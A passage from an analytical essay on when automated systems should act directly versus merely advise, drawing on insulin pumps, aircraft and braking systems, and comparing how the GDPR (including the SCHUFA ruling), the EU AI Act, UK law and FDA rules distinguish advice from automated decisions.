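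Newer pumps also raise the dose. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown and colleagues (2019) gave 112 patients a pump that adjusted insulin automatically and 56 a pump and sensor that they managed themselves. The first group's blood sugar was in the target range 61% of the time before the trial and 71% during it. In the second group it stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was about two and a half hours a day.

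Even good advice can fall short of direct control. Nimri and colleagues (2020) found that software that advised on insulin settings for 108 young patients did about as well as specialist doctors. But the settings changed only every few weeks, whereas an automatic pump can respond to a new reading every five minutes, including overnight.

The pump in Brown's trial, which uses software called Control-IQ, has several limits. It reduces or stops the background flow of insulin when it predicts low blood sugar. When it predicts high blood sugar, it can give an extra dose at most once an hour, and only 60% of the amount its formula calculates. If sensor readings stop for about 20 minutes, it returns to a preset rate. The wearer still has to enter meals, so a person still decides the largest doses of the day.

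### When more authority reduces harm

Withholding control protected the infusion patient because the pump stayed at its old rate when nobody acted, but sometimes staying on the present course is dangerous. An F-16 in a dive will crash unless a person or an automatic system pulls it up, so a reviewer who does nothing lets it crash.

Compared with a warning, automatic action lowers expected harm if

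p × (s − w) × H > f × F

Here p is how often the hazard arises, s is the share of accidents that automatic action prevents, w is the share that a warning prevents, and H is the harm of an accident. f is how often the system acts when it shouldn't, and F is the average harm when it does. With the figures from Aukema and colleagues, s − w is 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33. False braking would therefore have to cause 33 equally bad crashes for every 100 that cars with neither system would have, to cancel automatic braking's advantage over warnings.

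The designers of these systems kept the right-hand side small. They lowered f by using a narrow trigger. Auto GCAS, for example, acts only in a state that almost no pilot would choose to be in. They lowered F by giving the system control only briefly and having it take a known safe action. A wings-level climb is nearly always safer than hitting the ground, and two hours without background insulin rarely does serious harm.

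Boeing's MCAS was a poor candidate for direct control because it relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly, and pushed the nose down, which is very dangerous near the ground. Its benefit was also small, since the 737 MAX can fly safely without it.

Fully automatic insulin delivery meets these conditions less well than a pump that can only stop delivery, because it has authority all day and night and extra insulin is hard to take back. Limits on each dose have to provide the protection that a car's system gets from acting only briefly. Where a machine's action is less certain to be safe, designers may also leave the last step to a person, as they did with TCAS, although pilots must follow its instructions.

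### Lower average harm and new worst cases

The results above are averages. A false collision warning only makes a noise, but braking on a false alarm can cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened. Premise 4 is therefore true of some individual accidents, even where direct control reduces the total number.

| System | What a fault could do | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Pull up into another aircraft, or fail to pull up | One fixed manoeuvre, checks on subsystems, pilot override |
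| Automatic emergency braking | Brake hard in fast traffic | The car's brakes and the distance to the car behind |
| Automatic insulin delivery | Give insulin to someone who needs sugar | Limits on each extra dose, time between doses |

The insulin limits still allow a dangerous dose. Suppose a sensor sticks at 400 mg/dL when the wearer's blood sugar is really 120, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 50. To reach a target of 110, the formula gives a dose of 5.8 units. The pump delivers 60% of that, about 3.5 units, which is enough to lower blood sugar by 174. Without sugar or treatment, the wearer could die. A wearer who was only advised on the dose would take all 5.8 units if they trusted the reading, but they might feel well, doubt the sensor and test a drop of blood.

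Good trial results can't rule out rare faults like this. Brown's 112 patients had no severe episodes of low blood sugar in 56 patient-years of automatic delivery, but that is still compatible with a true rate of about one episode per 19 patient-years. Auto GCAS made 1,670 recoveries in test flights without a failure. Even if those tests were independent and resembled real emergencies, they could show only that the failure rate was probably below about one in 560.

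A faulty update or terrain map can also affect many machines at once. Suppose automatic braking prevents 100,000 crashes a year, and once a century an update makes cars brake for shadows, causing 50,000 crashes in a day. Automatic braking still prevents a net average of 99,500 crashes a year, but an update to cars that only warn their drivers could not cause that many crashes in a day.

Most of the evidence here comes from conventional software. Hobbs and Li state that Auto GCAS uses no machine learning. Control-IQ also predicts blood sugar with a conventional model, while some other pumps adjust their settings to the wearer's past insulin use. But many cars use neural networks to recognise vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, then apply fixed rules to decide when to brake. The crash studies don't separate these cars from the rest.

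Researchers are now applying machine learning to aircraft as well. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) points out that a runtime assurance system that steps in only when safety is threatened can supervise either a human pilot or a complex flight controller. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies learning by trial and error to the rescue system itself. The 13 pilots saved so far would be weak evidence that such a system is safe, because they were saved by a manoeuvre that engineers had fixed in advance and tested more than a thousand times.

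## How the law separates advice from automated decisions

Many laws apply stricter rules when software decides than when it advises, even though automatic brakes and insulin pumps show that taking a person out of a decision can prevent harm. Courts and regulators therefore need a way to tell the two apart. They can look at the output's formal role, the weight people actually give it, or the harm a wrong output could do. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, for example, depends largely on formal role. European privacy law seemed to do the same until a dispute over a loan changed that interpretation.

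### A refused loan and Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

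If Article 22 is read narrowly, a company can avoid it simply by putting a person between the software and the customer. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, first interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her.

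As Nathan Genicot recounts in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), SCHUFA told a woman that her credit score was 85.96%. It described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its customers made the loan decisions. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

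The Court of Justice answered yes, after going through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" that significantly affects someone. The court concluded that the word was broad enough to cover a calculated probability.
2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software calculated the score from personal data, and nobody disputed that this was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person.
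3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" if the applicant's score is too low.

The second step matters most for advisory systems. The court asked whether the *score*, rather than the bank's handling of the application, was automated, so having a bank employee sign every refusal doesn't take the score outside Article 22. The employee matters only at the third step, because a score has less effect if staff often depart from it.

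The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If SCHUFA's score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it. The bank might have to, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so OQ could have ended up without an explanation from either company.

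The ruling allows an agency to produce credit scores with this much influence only if one of the three exceptions applies. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law supplied one. That court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how companies use scores but not how they create them.

### The same score as decision and advice

Genicot welcomes the ruling but points out that a score's legal status now depends on how someone later uses it. Suppose one bank refuses everyone with a score below 90%, while another also considers income and often lends to people who score 85%. OQ's score of 85.96% would be a decision at the first bank and advice at the second, even though SCHUFA calculated it the same way for both. SCHUFA also has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, at which point it may not know who will use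 the score or how.

This is the main objection to the judgment, and a good one. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision, and notes that US law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores to consumers regardless of how anyone uses them. His proposal would give agencies a clear rule, but it would treat a score that determines the lender's decision the same as one the lender barely reads.

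In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing dispute the facts behind the judgment. In their experience as data protection lawyers, credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to rely on the score alone. But these contracts don't show what lenders actually do. They argue more convincingly that the ruling doesn't cover every AI tool that contributes to a decision, because it depends on the score carrying heavy weight.

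Even a finding that banks refuse nearly everyone with a low score is imperfect evidence of how much weight banks give the score, because staff who investigated each applicant thoroughly might refuse nearly all the same people. The judgment contains no evidence about what staff do when a score is wrong.

### Changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted this change. An April 2026 compromise described in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use. Under the compromise, a bank could call an automated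 decision necessary for a loan contract even if its staff could have made the decision instead.

The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament has yet to agree on its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects it to do so in February. The existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA interpretation apply until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect.

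The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with provisions that generally permit significant automated decisions, provided that people can find out about them, comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. It counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

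This wording covers the case of the nurse who presses "confirm" forty times without reading, because that involvement is hardly meaningful. But it focuses on the person who makes the final decision, whereas the SCHUFA judgment also applied to the company that supplied the score. UK courts may consider the judgment but do not have to follow it.

### Material influence under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can qualify in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU product rules, such as those for medical devices. It can also fall under a list of sensitive uses, which includes sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness and managing some critical infrastructure.

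High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Gowling WLG, a law firm, notes that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are still a draft. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months late.

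A system with a listed use can escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act gives four situations in which this may apply:

- **A narrow procedural task**, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- **Improving finished human work**, such as polishing the language of a document.
- **Checking for unusual patterns in past decisions**, such as whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading. The system must not be meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
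- **A preparatory task**, such as translating documents that somebody will use in an assessment.

The exemption for checking past decisions relies on people to defend their first judgement, which they don't always do. In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, some people gave up a correct verdict after seeing a wrong AI assessment. Software that checks a teacher's grades could similarly lead the teacher to change a correct grade, even if nobody meant it to influence grading.

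The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. A credit score like SCHUFA's would therefore be high-risk whichever bank bought it, which avoids Genicot's problem of a score's legal status depending on the buyer. The drawback is that a score would be high-risk even if every lender ignored it. Developers also can't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a system into parts. According to Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual.

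The rules on safety components depend more on what happens when something fails. The Act defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. A system that only monitors water pressure can qualify, because engineers may rely on its warnings. This is a sensible way to treat advice that people need to avoid an accident. But for infrastructure, the Act covers only certain sectors, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Its list of sensitive uses includes programs that sort job applications but not programs that can sell billions of dollars' worth of shares.

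### What Article 14 requires of reviewers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system with a button or a similar procedure. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

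The authority requirement matters because training alone wouldn't have helped a naviHealth employee who feared being fired for disagreeing. But Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an action before it happens. A design that let the infusion model run the pump by itself might comply if a nurse stood by with a stop button.

The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Here the law requires gated execution, so nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate. Whether the check works depends on how independent the two people are, since both may be looking at the same blurred photograph.

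Article 14 is also open to Green's criticism that oversight rules require people to do more than they can. A nurse who is aware of automation bias may still have no second blood-pressure reading to check the system against. The duty would be easier to test if developers had to show how many planted errors their overseers caught.

### When US medical software is not a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

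1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations.

The last condition is meant to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software when treating a patient. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets it out in full. The condition gets closer than most laws to what makes advice safe. A doctor who can see that a recommendation is based on a patient's out-of-date weight has a reason to reject it, which a doctor who sees only a number would lack.

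However, the fourth condition concerns what the software is *intended* to enable. Software that lists every reason for a recommendation can meet it even if doctors never read them, just as the gauges went unread in Skitka's flight simulator.

In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, whereas the old guidance expected software to offer several options. Such software can still be a device under the statute, so a later administration could resume enforcement without new legislation.

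Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the FDA made changes of this size without inviting public comment. The agency's commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns developers that software for time-critical decisions can still bring them under FDA oversight. This limit makes sense because a doctor with two minutes to act can't do much independent review.

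### Grading influence against consequence

When a company submits evidence from a model to support a drug application, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 grades "model risk" by two factors. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to an answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the answer were wrong.

In one of the FDA's examples, a company wants to use a model to pick out patients at low risk of a life-threatening reaction to a drug. These patients could go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. If the model alone decides who goes home, its influence is high. A wrong answer could leave a patient at home during a fatal reaction, so the consequence is also high, and the company needs strong evidence that the model is reliable. If a blood test also had to show that the patient was at low risk, the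 model's influence would be lower, but the consequence would be just as serious.

This method separates influence from consequence, which the SCHUFA judgment and the clinical software rules tend to merge. Influence affects how likely a model's error is to become a wrong decision, and consequence is how severe that decision is. Together they resemble expected harm, so the method is less suited to assessing the worst case if a low influence grade can offset a high consequence grade.

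*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes using a similar assessment to choose the kind of supervision. It recommends active human involvement in decisions for high- and medium-risk systems, and monitoring with occasional intervention for low-risk ones. It acknowledges that review can cause dangerous delays in emergencies. The F-16's ground-avoidance system is an extreme case. High risk justifies requiring more evidence, but not always human approval.

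### One sepsis tool under three laws

A hypothetical model estimates from hospital records whether each patient is developing sepsis. The hospital could use it in four ways. In the first two, doctors get a list of the estimates, with the readings behind each one, before the morning round. In the third, the software sounds an urgent alarm. In the fourth, it starts a pump that delivers antibiotics.

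| How the hospital uses the model | Automated decision under the GDPR? | High-risk under the AI Act? | Medical device under US law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning list; doctors examine each patient and often disagree | Probably not | Yes | Possibly not |
| Same list; doctors treat nearly everyone on it and nobody else | Probably | Yes | Possibly not |
| Urgent alarm; doctors examine each patient and often disagree | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
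| Software starts the pump | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The GDPR column changes when the doctors stop using their own judgement, even though the software stays the same. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the list then determines who gets treatment. This could be a problem for the hospital, because automated decisions that use health data require the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and a patient with sepsis may be too confused to consent.

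The AI Act column is the same throughout. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs an independent assessment under EU medical device rules, which makes it high-risk under the Act's rules for regulated products. The exemption for systems without material influence on decisions applies only to the Act's list of sensitive uses, so the hospital can't rely on it even if its doctors rarely follow the model. The high-risk duties would apply from August 2028.

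In the US column, the answer depends on how urgent the output is. The morning list might qualify for the exclusion if it uses readings that staff have entered in the chart and doctors have time to check them. An alarm leaves less time, and the FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device. Doctors who follow the morning list without thinking do not change its intended use, so the second row has the same answer as the first.

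The GDPR and US law differ most in the second and third rows. The GDPR is stricter about a list that doctors obey than about an alarm that they question, while US law is stricter about the alarm. Both positions are reasonable, because doctors who obey the list don't guard against its errors, and doctors who answer an alarm may have too little time to notice an error.

### Whether any of the tests measures authority

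Suppose the hospital has moved to the arrangement in the table's last row and is choosing between two pumps. One holds a single standard dose for one patient. The other draws on a large tank and supplies every bed on the ward. The second pump gives the model far more actuator authority, but in the table, both count as an automated decision, a high-risk system and a medical device.

The size of the tank affects what engineers have to prove later, but not whether these laws treat the output as advice or as a decision. Developers of high-risk AI must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and a company that applies to sell a pump in the United States must address the danger of an overdose. A system that the law has already excluded as advice may never be examined for these risks.

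Decision consequence comes closest to measuring authority, because a larger tank makes a wrong decision more serious. But the grade also depends on everything else that affects the outcome, such as how ill the patients are. It also doesn't separate the size of an action from its speed, reach or reversibility, so a regulator could not tell from a grade of "high" whether to ask for a smaller tank, a slower pump or a separate pump for each bed.

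The US market access rule for stockbrokers is much simpler and works better, because its cap on total exposure applies regardless of how closely anyone reviewed the order.
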